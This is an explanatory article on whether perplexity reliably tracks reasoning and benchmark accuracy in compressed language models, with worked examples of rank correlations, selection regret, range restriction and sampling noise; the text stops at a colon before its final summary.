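# When Perplexity Stops Tracking Reasoning Accuracy in Compressed Language Models

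## What is perplexity, and why is it used to judge compressed models?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The biggest models need more memory than most computers have. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 326 GB, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, *GPTQ*, 2022). Engineers therefore make compressed copies, which need less memory but lose some quality. One model usually has many such copies, and someone has to choose among them.

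llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, lists more than forty compressed copies of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Here are a few of them beside the 16-bit version:

| Copy | Size (GiB) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.97 | 6.23 |
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 7.96 | 6.23 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 4.58 | 6.41 |
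| 4-bit (q4_0) | 4.34 | 6.70 |
| 3-bit (q3_K_M) | 3.74 | 6.89 |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 2.96 | 9.75 |
| 1-bit (iq1_S) | 1.88 | 58.1 to 63.2 |

A compressed model's size determines whether it will fit in memory. Its quality is usually judged by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text (here WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles). Lower perplexity is better. By this measure, the 8-bit copy matches the original at about half the size, the 4-bit copies are slightly worse, and the 1-bit copies are badly damaged. But people mostly use language models to get correct answers, which perplexity does not measure directly.

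### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs as the probability shrinks. The average loss over a text is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

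Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The losses in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 3, which average 7/4, so the perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.36. Natural logarithms give an average of 1.213 and the same perplexity, e^1.213. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) gives an equivalent description: perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The four probabilities here multiply to 1/128, the fourth root of which is about 0.297, and the inverse of that root is about 3.36.

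A single bad prediction can raise perplexity substantially. If the last token had received a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the losses would average 3.5 and the perplexity would be 11.3.

### When two perplexities are comparable

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, the same model can have different values, most obviously on different texts. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that a model can predict news articles well and still do badly on source code or medical text.

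Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If the passage above were cut into seven tokens instead of four, with the same overall probability of 1/128, its perplexity would be exactly 2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, therefore advises readers of its guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* to take tokenization into account when they compare models. Compressed copies of one model normally share its tokenizer, so perplexity is more reliable for comparing them than for comparing unrelated models.

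Perplexity also depends on how much context the model has for each token. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators split long texts into windows, and the first tokens in each window have almost no context to help predict them. Hugging Face ran GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on WikiText-2 in separate windows of 1,024 tokens and got a perplexity of 19.44. When each window overlapped half of the previous one, the perplexity fell to 16.44.

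Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect across several models in *Rethinking Perplexity* and found that widening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens cut perplexity by 57 to 62 percent. When they scored whole sequences without a sliding window, Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity fell from 10.17 on sequences of 1,024 tokens to 8.16 on sequences of 8,192. Perplexity also fell with length in compressed models. For a small Llama 3.2 model, a copy compressed with SmoothQuant went from 14.0 at about 1,000 tokens to 11.4 at about 8,000, and a 4-bit copy made with AWQ went from 15.2 to 12.6. SmoothQuant has the lower perplexity at both lengths, but AWQ would look better if its result at 8,000 tokens were compared with SmoothQuant's at 1,000.

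Compression papers deal with this by convention. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) joins the test text, tokenizes it once and cuts it into non-overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. Software details still affect the result, and the llama.cpp project warns that its numbers are not directly comparable with those of other projects.

### Ways to compress a model

*Quantization* stores each number with fewer bits. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common 8-bit scheme, which finds the largest absolute value in a block of numbers, scales the block so that this value becomes 127, and rounds everything to whole numbers. If the largest value is 2.54, the scaling factor is 50, and a weight of 0.333 becomes 16.65, rounds to 17 and converts back to 0.34. If the same block also contains an outlier of 25.4, the factor drops to 5 and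 the same weight converts back to 0.4. Better methods work around such outliers or, like GPTQ, adjust the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. GPTQ reduced OPT-175B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, to 3 bits per weight and roughly 63 GB, which fits on one 80 GB processor.

*Pruning* removes parts of the model. It can set single weights to zero, either anywhere in a matrix or in a pattern that suits the hardware, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights (the 2:4 pattern). Structured pruning removes whole attention heads (the parallel parts of a layer that relate each token to earlier ones), internal channels, or entire layers (depth pruning). Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, prefer structured pruning because it leaves an ordinary, smaller model that standard hardware runs efficiently.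 But removing larger units can do far more harm. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), pruning 30 percent of Nemotron-Mini-4B by single weights gave a perplexity of 52.69, while pruning 30 percent by attention heads gave 4,775.

*Low-rank compression* replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. Multiplying a 4,096-by-1,024 matrix by a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix gives a matrix of the same size, but the two factors hold only about 8.4 million numbers in total. The product can only approximate the original, so the aim is to discard the part that matters least.

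Most of these methods need *calibration data*, a small sample of text used to find which weights matter when the model runs. The usual sample, used in GPTQ and in the pruning method *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), is 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. The algorithm compresses the model one layer at a time, looking for the smaller version of each layer whose outputs on this sample stay closest to the original layer's outputs. Which segments are drawn seems to matter little. In *Beyond Size*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023) pruned Llama-2-7B with five different random samples and got perplexities between 6.86 and 6.89. The type of text seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues calibrate on the training part of WikiText-2 and then report perplexity on its test part, which may give them an unfair advantage over a method calibrated on general web text.

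### How benchmarks produce a score

Downstream accuracy is the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. Evaluators get a model's answer in one of two ways.

One way to score a multiple-choice question is to compute the model's loss on each option, given the question, and count the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The model doesn't generate any text. Total loss grows with length, so evaluators often divide it by the option's length, which can change the answer. If option A has a total loss of 2.0 over 10 characters and option B has 2.8 over 20, the model's choice is A by total loss but B by loss per character (0.20 against 0.14). *QuLoC* (2026), a study of low-rank compression, reports length-normalized accuracy on five benchmarks and plain accuracy on a sixth, while *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* reports plain accuracy throughout.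 Comparing accuracies across papers therefore requires as much care as comparing perplexities.

Perplexity and this kind of accuracy are calculated from the same token losses. According to *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), accuracy depends on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on the absolute size of the losses.

The other way is to have the model generate an answer, usually after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The model has to build on tokens it produced itself. A program then extracts the final answer and checks it against the answer key.

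Compression papers use the word "reasoning" for quite different tests:

- **Commonsense multiple choice.** HellaSwag asks for the sensible continuation of a scene, WinoGrande which of two nouns fits a blank, PIQA which of two methods achieves a practical goal. ARC consists of school science questions in an easy and a challenge set, and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Evaluators nearly always score these by the probability of the listed options. Blind guessing earns about 50 percent on WinoGrande and PIQA and about 25 percent on HellaSwag and ARC.
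- **Multi-step arithmetic.** GSM8K contains school word problems that take several calculations in a row. The model generates its solution, and only the final number counts.
- **Factual recall.** Benchmarks such as FreebaseQA ask for a fact with no passage to consult. This is memory and not reasoning, although the border is blurred: many ARC questions are hard to answer without knowing some science.

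The same compression can reduce these abilities by different amounts. Das and colleagues report that after SparseGPT removed half of Qwen3-14B's weights, the model's average over six mostly commonsense benchmarks fell from 74.65 to 72.40 percent, while its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.84 to 76.35 percent. Factual recall can fall even further. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 2:4 patterned pruning removed over 97 percent of a model's FreebaseQA accuracy while perplexity stayed reasonable.

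### The case for perplexity

Compression researchers had good reasons to rely on perplexity, even though many benchmarks were available and perplexity does not test whether a model can answer questions.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure. It needs no task labels, which is why *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) calls it a common quick check after compression. Any text will do, and the model only has to read it, whereas on GSM8K the model has to write out a solution to every problem. A small sample may be enough. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, perplexity on 20 text samples correlated at 0.985 with perplexity on all 1,940. The values were off by 2.21 points on average, but the ranking of the configurations was the same. *Revisiting Offline Compression* (2023) recommended a variant of perplexity as a low-compute first check on compressed parts of BERT,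 an older model that learns by filling in blanks.

Perplexity is also continuous. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on quantized models and judged perplexity the better metric because every sample contributes a graded value, while a benchmark question is scored only right or wrong. If compression lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.6 to 0.5 while the runner-up stays at 0.3, the answer and the accuracy stay the same, but the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69. In their experiments, lower perplexity also went with higher accuracy, which became much of the argument for using perplexity alone.

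Perplexity is a graded measure, so it gives steadier comparisons than accuracy. OpenBookQA, another common multiple-choice benchmark, has 500 test questions, so a score of 45 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, often more than the gap between two compression methods. Frantar and Alistarh, who call perplexity "a challenging and stable metric", encountered this noise when they pruned OPT-175B to the 2:4 pattern, the most restrictive they tried. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) rose from 75.59 to 80.92 percent, though deleting half the weights is unlikely to have improved its abilities. Perplexity worsened as expected, from 8.35 to 8.74, and the average over five benchmarks fell from 70.29 to 69.11.

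Finally, perplexity can detect small amounts of damage. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues describe it as "very sensitive to quantization degradation", and Frantar and colleagues chose it for the same reason. In the llama.cpp figures, one 5-bit copy of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 6.289, give or take 0.038. Measured token by token on the same text, its perplexity is higher than the original model's by 0.057, give or take 0.003. Much of the uncertainty comes from the text and cancels when both models are tested on the same text, so a loss of under one percent is easy to detect.

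Perplexity is also hard to interpret, which Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, who use it themselves, call a serious drawback. Nobody can readily say what a rise from 6.2 to 6.4 means for a person asking questions, so the two report accuracies in the main text of their paper.

### Proxy and target

Here perplexity is a *proxy*, the quantity that people measure or minimize, and correct answers are the *target*, the quantity they want. Das and colleagues also used perplexity to configure their pruning method. They tried several ways of grouping weights for comparison, kept the one with the lowest perplexity, and chose a scaling factor the same way. Any gap between proxy and target therefore affects both the design of the compressed model and its evaluation.

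Perplexity and accuracy can disagree about which compressed model is better, even in ordinary results tables. Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B by 30 percent with their own method and with an older one, LoRAP, which mixes pruning with low-rank compression. Their method had the better perplexity on WikiText-2, 9.73 against 10.28, but LoRAP had the better average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks, 55.4 percent against 54.9. The half-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so this pair alone proves little. Distinguishing a real disagreement from noise requires many candidate models and a way to compare their complete rankings by perplexity and by accuracy.

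## How is disagreement between two rankings measured?

Suppose an engineer makes five compressed copies of one model and measures each copy's perplexity and its accuracy on a 1,000-question benchmark. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Rank by perplexity | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 11 | 63 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 61 | 3 | 2 |
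| D | 14 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

The two rankings agree on the worst copies but not on the best one. A researcher could summarize the table as a correlation of 0.95, as a rank correlation of 0.70 or 0.60, or as 3 accuracy points lost by choosing the wrong copy. These summaries are all correct, but they give very different impressions of how useful perplexity is.

### Correlation coefficients

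Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For *n* models with perplexities *x* and accuracies *y*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here the mean perplexity is 13.4 and the mean accuracy is 58.4. Model E's perplexity is 6.6 above the mean and its accuracy is 8.4 below, so it adds 6.6 × −8.4 = −55.4 to the top of the fraction. The total over all five models is −75.8 and the bottom of the fraction is 80.0, so *r* is −0.95. The minus sign means that accuracy falls as perplexity rises. Since lower perplexity is better, the two measures agree strongly.

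But nearly three quarters of that total comes from E. Without E, Pearson's correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.61. It also depends on the scale. If the engineer used loss (the logarithm of perplexity) instead of perplexity, the correlation for all five models would be 0.92, even though loss and perplexity always rank models identically.

Someone choosing a model mostly cares about the order. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks instead of the raw numbers. When no models tie, it simplifies to

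$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences for A to E are −2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. If models do tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy together, and the simplified formula no longer holds exactly.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the model with the lower perplexity also has the higher accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower accuracy. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

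$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five models make ten pairs. Only A–B and A–C are discordant, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. Tau is often smaller than rho on the same data, so a tau of 0.60 in one paper does not necessarily mean worse agreement than a rho of 0.70 in another.

Ties are common in benchmark results, because accuracy on 100 questions can only move in whole points. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a version of tau that corrects for them, known as tau-b:

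$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

*P* and *Q* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, *T* is the number of pairs that tie only on the first measure, and *U* is the number that tie only on the second. If C had scored 60 instead of 61, it would tie with A on accuracy. Then *P* = 8, *Q* = 1, *T* = 0 and *U* = 1, so tau-b would be 7/√90, or 0.74. The uncorrected formula would give 0.70.

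The share of pairs ordered correctly is easier to interpret than tau. It is 8 out of 10 here, and without ties it always equals (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0 means half the pairs are ordered correctly, as expected by chance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, call this share decision accuracy. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use it for quantized models. They found that perplexity correctly ordered 33 of 34 pairs by how much factual question-answering ability the models lost, equivalent to a tau of 0.94.

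None of the rank measures account for the size of the differences. Rho, tau and the share of pairs would be the same if E's accuracy were 5 percent instead of 50.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Selection regret is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the candidate with the lowest perplexity:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i\,(\text{accuracy}_i) - \text{accuracy}_{\,\text{lowest perplexity}}$$

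In the example, choosing by perplexity selects A, which scores 60, while B scores 63, so the regret is 3 points. A random pick would score 58.4 on average, an expected regret of 4.6, so using perplexity helps a little.

Regret depends only on the top of the ranking. If A were the most accurate model but the other four were in exactly the reverse order, rho would be 0 and tau −0.2, but regret would be 0. Regret is therefore the measure for an engineer who will deploy a single model, while pairwise agreement should matter more to a researcher who plans to use perplexity for many comparisons, among both good and bad models.

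Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) added two more measures in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* They were testing oracle pruning, an old method that removes the weights whose removal raises the training loss least. They pruned networks in many different ways, retrained each one, and checked whether the loss right after pruning predicted performance after retraining, which it mostly did not on modern networks.

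Feng and colleagues' *counterexample ratio* is the share of all pairs in which the model with the lower loss has the worse result. With perplexity in place of loss, the example has 2 counterexamples in 10 pairs, or 20 percent. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. They introduced the ratio for large networks, where they could study only a few models and did not think a correlation would be rigorous.

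Their *anomaly ratio* is the share of all candidates that do better than the one with the lowest loss. B and C both beat A, so the anomaly ratio is 2 in 5, or 40 percent. The three researchers require both ratios to be well below 50 percent, the level they expect from chance.

That is about right for the anomaly ratio when there are many candidates (some networks had 1,000), but the chance level is lower when there are few. On average, (*n* − 1)/2 of *n* models are better than a random pick, so the expected ratio is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), or 40 percent for five models. Perplexity picked the middle model of five, which also gives a ratio of 40 percent, so by this measure it did no better than chance. It looked better on regret because a random pick is sometimes E, which is very bad.

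### The sign trap

Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are both better, so the correlation between their raw values is negative when the two measures agree. In the example, rho is −0.70 for the raw values and +0.70 if the researcher first ranks the models from best to worst on each measure. Papers use both methods, and some do not specify which.

Feng and colleagues calculate tau from the raw numbers. They count oracle pruning as valid if tau is below −0.2 between loss and final accuracy, or above +0.2 between loss and final *loss*, with a p-value under 5 percent in either case. Their general introduction to tau describes −1 as "a perfect disagreement between the two rankings". That is true of the numbers, but because lower loss is better, a tau of −1 between loss and accuracy means the two measures agree perfectly on which models are better. In one of their experiments, 26 of 45 pairs were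 counterexamples, and they report a tau of (26 − 19)/45, or +0.16, which is positive but indicates weak disagreement about which models are better.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports a rho of −0.884 across 80 language models between compression rate and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is strong agreement, because a lower compression rate, like a lower loss, is better. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a rho of +0.96 across nine heavily quantized models between the rise in perplexity and the loss of the ability to define rare words. This is also strong agreement, because both measures increase with damage to the model. Patel and colleagues flip the sign of every measure for which lower is better before computing correlations, so that a positive rho always means agreement.

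*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy for models with whole layers removed, but does not state its sign convention. Using the paper's scores to rank one group of seven models from best to worst on each measure reproduces the −0.78 at the bottom of its reported range, so a negative correlation there means the rankings disagree. Under the convention of *Uncheatable Eval*, −0.78 would mean they agree.

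From here on, positive always means agreement: lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy.

### Close candidates and range restriction

Most people can reject model E without a statistic. The practical choice is between A, B and C. The next table repeats the measurements as the weakest models are progressively removed.

| Candidates | Pearson | Rho | Tau | Pairs correct | Anomaly ratio | Regret |
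|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 8 of 10 | 40% | 3 |
| A to D | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 4 of 6 | 50% | 3 |
| A to C | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 3 |

Every correlation has gone from clearly positive to negative, although no model has changed and the regret is still 3 points. Among A, B and C, choosing by perplexity is worse than choosing at random, which would have an expected regret of 1.7 points.

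A correlation weakens when only similar candidates remain, even if the relation between perplexity and accuracy is the same everywhere. This effect is called range restriction. Suppose that, over a wide range of models, accuracy follows a straight line in perplexity with random scatter around it, and that Pearson's correlation is 0.90. The line then accounts for 0.81 of the variance in accuracy (the square of 0.90) and the scatter for 0.19. If we keep only models whose perplexities spread half as widely, the line's contribution falls to a quarter of its former value, about 0.20, while the scatter still contributes 0.19. The correlation becomes √(0.2025/0.3925), or 0.72. With a fifth of the original spread, it is 0.38.

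Researchers on automatic summarization encountered this problem years ago. They often judge systems with ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary, and justify it by its correlation with human judgments. Deutsch and colleagues pointed out that the systems used to calculate such correlations differ widely. In one dataset, the systems fell into clusters about 5 ROUGE points apart, whereas new papers on the standard news dataset claimed an average improvement of 0.5 points. When Deutsch and colleagues recomputed tau using only pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the correlation with human judgments was close to 0.

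The same restriction can be applied to perplexity. In the example, four pairs are within 2 perplexity points (A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D). Perplexity orders two of these pairs correctly and two incorrectly, for a tau of 0. It orders the other six pairs correctly.

A single very bad system is the extreme case. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers among machine translation systems often led to falsely confident conclusions about how well a metric works. A simple check is to remove the outlier and recompute the correlation. *Saying, Not Knowing* does this for one of its nine quantized models, which had collapsed entirely, and rho only falls from 0.96 to 0.95. In the invented example, removing E lowers rho from 0.70 to 0.40.

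Range restriction is sometimes a reason to discount a low correlation, because even a decent proxy would correlate weakly across near-identical models. But if the real decision is between near-identical models, the low correlation is the relevant one.

### Pooled groups

Compression studies often combine groups of models that differ in bit width, amount of pruning, or base model. The correlation across all the models can differ from the correlation within each group, even in sign.

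Suppose A, B and C are 4-bit copies made by three different methods, D and E are 2-bit copies, and D and E swap accuracies, so D scores 50 and E scores 58. Rho is −0.50 within the 4-bit group and −1 within the 2-bit group, where the only pair is in the wrong order. Across all five models, however, rho is +0.60, mostly because 4-bit copies are better than 2-bit copies, which is already known without measuring perplexity.

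*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a real example with a different proxy, comparing how much accuracy quantized image classifiers lose with how often their five top-ranked answers change. The correlation was 0.83 when pooled over all quantization settings, but averaged 0.33 within a setting. In the 4-bit setting closest to normal use, it was 0.09 for one model and 0.23 for the other, and neither value was distinguishable from zero.

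Sign changes are rarer, or at least less dramatic. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of African-language text classification that did not involve compression, found a pooled correlation of +0.050 and a within-language correlation of −0.027. Both are so close to zero that the change of sign means little by itself. A more worrying result from the same study is a pooled correlation of 0.296, which would have looked like a useful signal but shrank to 0.061 once the researchers accounted for language.

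Pooling different base models is also difficult because their perplexities may be based on different tokenizers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compare only settings of the same model, then add up the pairs across four models, so differences in quality between the base models don't affect the result.

### Noise in the accuracies

So far the accuracies have been exact. In reality a benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample would give another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, for questions marked right or wrong. With accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions it is

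$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 60 percent on 1,000 questions, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/1000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

Noise of this size weakens a correlation even if the proxy is perfect. Write each measured accuracy as the true accuracy plus an error, and assume the errors are unrelated to perplexity. The errors then leave the covariance between perplexity and accuracy unchanged on average, but they add to the variance of accuracy, which is in the denominator of Pearson's formula. The result is

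$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{variance of true accuracies}}{\text{variance of true accuracies} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

*R* is the reliability of the accuracy scores. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the standard error is also 1.5 points, the two variances are equal and *R* is 0.5. The maximum expected correlation is then √0.5, or about 0.71, and a proxy with a true correlation of 0.80 would have an expected observed correlation of about 0.57. With 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the maximum rises to about 0.95. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, but noise also scrambles ranks, so it lowers rho and tau in a similar way.

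This ceiling assumes that the errors in the models' scores are independent, as if each model had its own set of questions. Normally they all answer the same ones, so an easy sample raises every score together and doesn't affect the ranking. Compressed copies of one model tend to get the same questions right, so most of their error may be shared in this way. If nine tenths of the error variance is common to all the models, the ceiling in the example is about 0.95 again, without any extra questions.

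Miller therefore advises comparing two models question by question. If model B scores 3 points higher than model A and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the gap could easily be luck. But if B is right on 60 questions that A gets wrong, and A is right on 30 that B gets wrong, the net gain is still 30 questions and the paired standard error is about √90 questions, or 0.9 points. The gap is then more than three standard errors. The two accuracies in a results table are not enough to do this calculation.

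Detecting a smaller gap takes many more questions. In a worked example with plausible but fictional parameters, Miller finds that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 1-point difference, like the one between A and C, would take about 8,700.

The simple formula can also give a standard error that is far too small. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions refer to the same passage, Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 when treating each passage as one unit and 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

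Random token sampling adds further noise to scores on generated answers, such as chains of thought. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking every question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, in which questions of every difficulty are equally common, a second answer per question reduces the variance of the score by a third. Further repeats can't bring the total reduction above two thirds, because the choice of questions is still random. Token sampling doesn't affect multiple-choice tests scored from the model's probabilities.

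Measured regret tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one. If five models were equally good and had independent errors of 1.5 points, the top score would on average be 1.7 points above the true accuracy. The measured regret would then be about 1.7 points for any method of choosing, even though the real regret is zero. One remedy is to find the best model on half of the questions and measure its advantage on the other half.

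### Few models, and repeated ones

More questions make each accuracy more precise, but they do not add models, and a correlation over five models rests on five points.

A permutation test shows that a rho of 0.70 from five models is weak evidence of a relationship. If perplexity and accuracy were unrelated, every ordering of the accuracies would be equally likely. Five models have 120 orderings, and 14 of them, or 12 percent, give a rho of 0.70 or more. If equally strong disagreement would also have counted as a finding, the figure is 28 in 120, or 23 percent. This probability is called the p-value, and the usual threshold is 5 percent. The example would fail the rule of Feng and colleagues because its p-value is too high, although its tau is large enough.

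With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal passes the two-sided test. With four models, no result passes, because those two outcomes alone make up 2 of the 24 possible orderings, or 8 percent.

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) preregistered the prediction that a certain pruning mistake would do more harm in models where one attention head dominates the importance scores. Across four models the correlation was −0.80, the opposite of the prediction. But a third of all possible orderings of four models give a correlation at least that far from zero. Two of the four points were also very noisy. And in each of the two pairs of related models, the larger one had the more dominant head, so a difference in size might explain the result. Mishra reported the question as unresolved.

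Confidence intervals tell the same story. The standard method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, transforms the coefficient so that its error is roughly normal, adds the usual margin, and transforms back. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the version for each coefficient. For rho at the 95 percent level it is

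$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

For Pearson's correlation the numerator under the root is 1. For tau it is 0.437, and the denominator is *n* − 4. With a rho of 0.70 the interval is:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.59 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

These are approximations, and the one for five models is rough at best. Still, five models are clearly too few to distinguish an excellent proxy from a harmful one.

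The number of pairs may overstate the amount of evidence. Five models make ten pairs and twenty make 190, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's 34 pairs come from 18 compressed settings. They resampled settings rather than pairs to compute the interval around their 0.97, which runs from 0.85 to 1.00.

Some candidates can also be identical. Suppose that seven algorithms compress a model and three of them arrive at model E. Counting E three times raises rho from 0.70 to 0.88, which would count as significant in a standard table for seven models, even though the duplicates add no information. In one of Kim and colleagues' settings, seven search algorithms produced only five different models. Kim and colleagues present their correlations as general trends and not as "statistically rigorous results", which is fair, given seven entries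 and one random seed per setting.

### Resampling questions, models and seeds

The interval formula assumes normally distributed scores, which benchmark results often are not. The bootstrap avoids that assumption. A researcher draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the coefficient, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these coefficients. Redrawing only the questions shows how the coefficient might change for the same models on other questions, while redrawing only the models shows how it might change for other models on the same questions.

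Deutsch and colleagues (2021) tested which version works. They split the systems and documents of three summarization datasets in half, computed a 95 percent interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. It did so 58 to 70 percent of the time when they redrew only the documents, and 76 to 81 percent when they redrew only the systems. Redrawing both worked best, at 82 to 98 percent, while the Fisher formula reached 72 to 87 percent. So a study that redraws only benchmark questions will tend to understate the uncertainty about models it has not tested.

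The bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample, though. With five models, about a third of the redrawn sets would leave out E, and the coefficient would vary widely depending on whether E was included.

Compression adds another source of chance because a different random sample of calibration data can lead the algorithm to remove different parts of the model. For each seed, Mishra drew new calibration problems, scored the attention heads, pruned, and tested again on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. For one model with 7 billion parameters, Mishra compared two ways of choosing heads. The difference in accuracy was −7.2 points with one seed, +22.8 with another and −18.8 with a third. Any one of these runs alone would have seemed to show a real difference between the methods. Mishra calculated intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws seeds as well as test questions, and the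 interval for this model runs from −18.6 to +21.2 points.

By contrast, Das and colleagues got perplexities within 0.03 of each other across five calibration samples. They pruned a different model and removed single weights, not heads, so the two results don't conflict. But accuracy can vary across seeds even when perplexity is steady, so researchers have to check accuracy separately.

Comparing how well two proxies, such as perplexity and a task-based score, correlate with accuracy requires a separate test, because both correlations depend on the same accuracies. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for this too. The researcher puts both proxies on a common scale, randomly swaps values between them, and counts how often the gap between the two correlations is larger than it was in the original data.

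The number of proxies a researcher tried also matters. Patel and colleagues built a library of 80 proxies for predicting the results of reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. The best combination of three, chosen using all the results, reached an average rho of 0.88. When they chose the combination using only some of the benchmarks and models and tested it on held-out benchmarks, the average was 0.78, so the 0.88 partly reflects how many proxies they had to choose from.

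### What a sound study reports

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full list of scores, with one row per model and, if possible, the question-level results. Readers can then compute any coefficient, remove outliers, split groups and find duplicates. The full tables made it possible to work out the signs of Kim and colleagues' coefficients.

A report should next state the text and window length used to measure perplexity, the benchmark and its number of questions, and the numbers of *different* models and calibration seeds. It should give the coefficient with its sign convention, an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both models and questions, and separate values for each group and for close candidates. It should also give the regret, with the regret of a random pick for comparison.

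For the invented example, all of this fits in a few lines:

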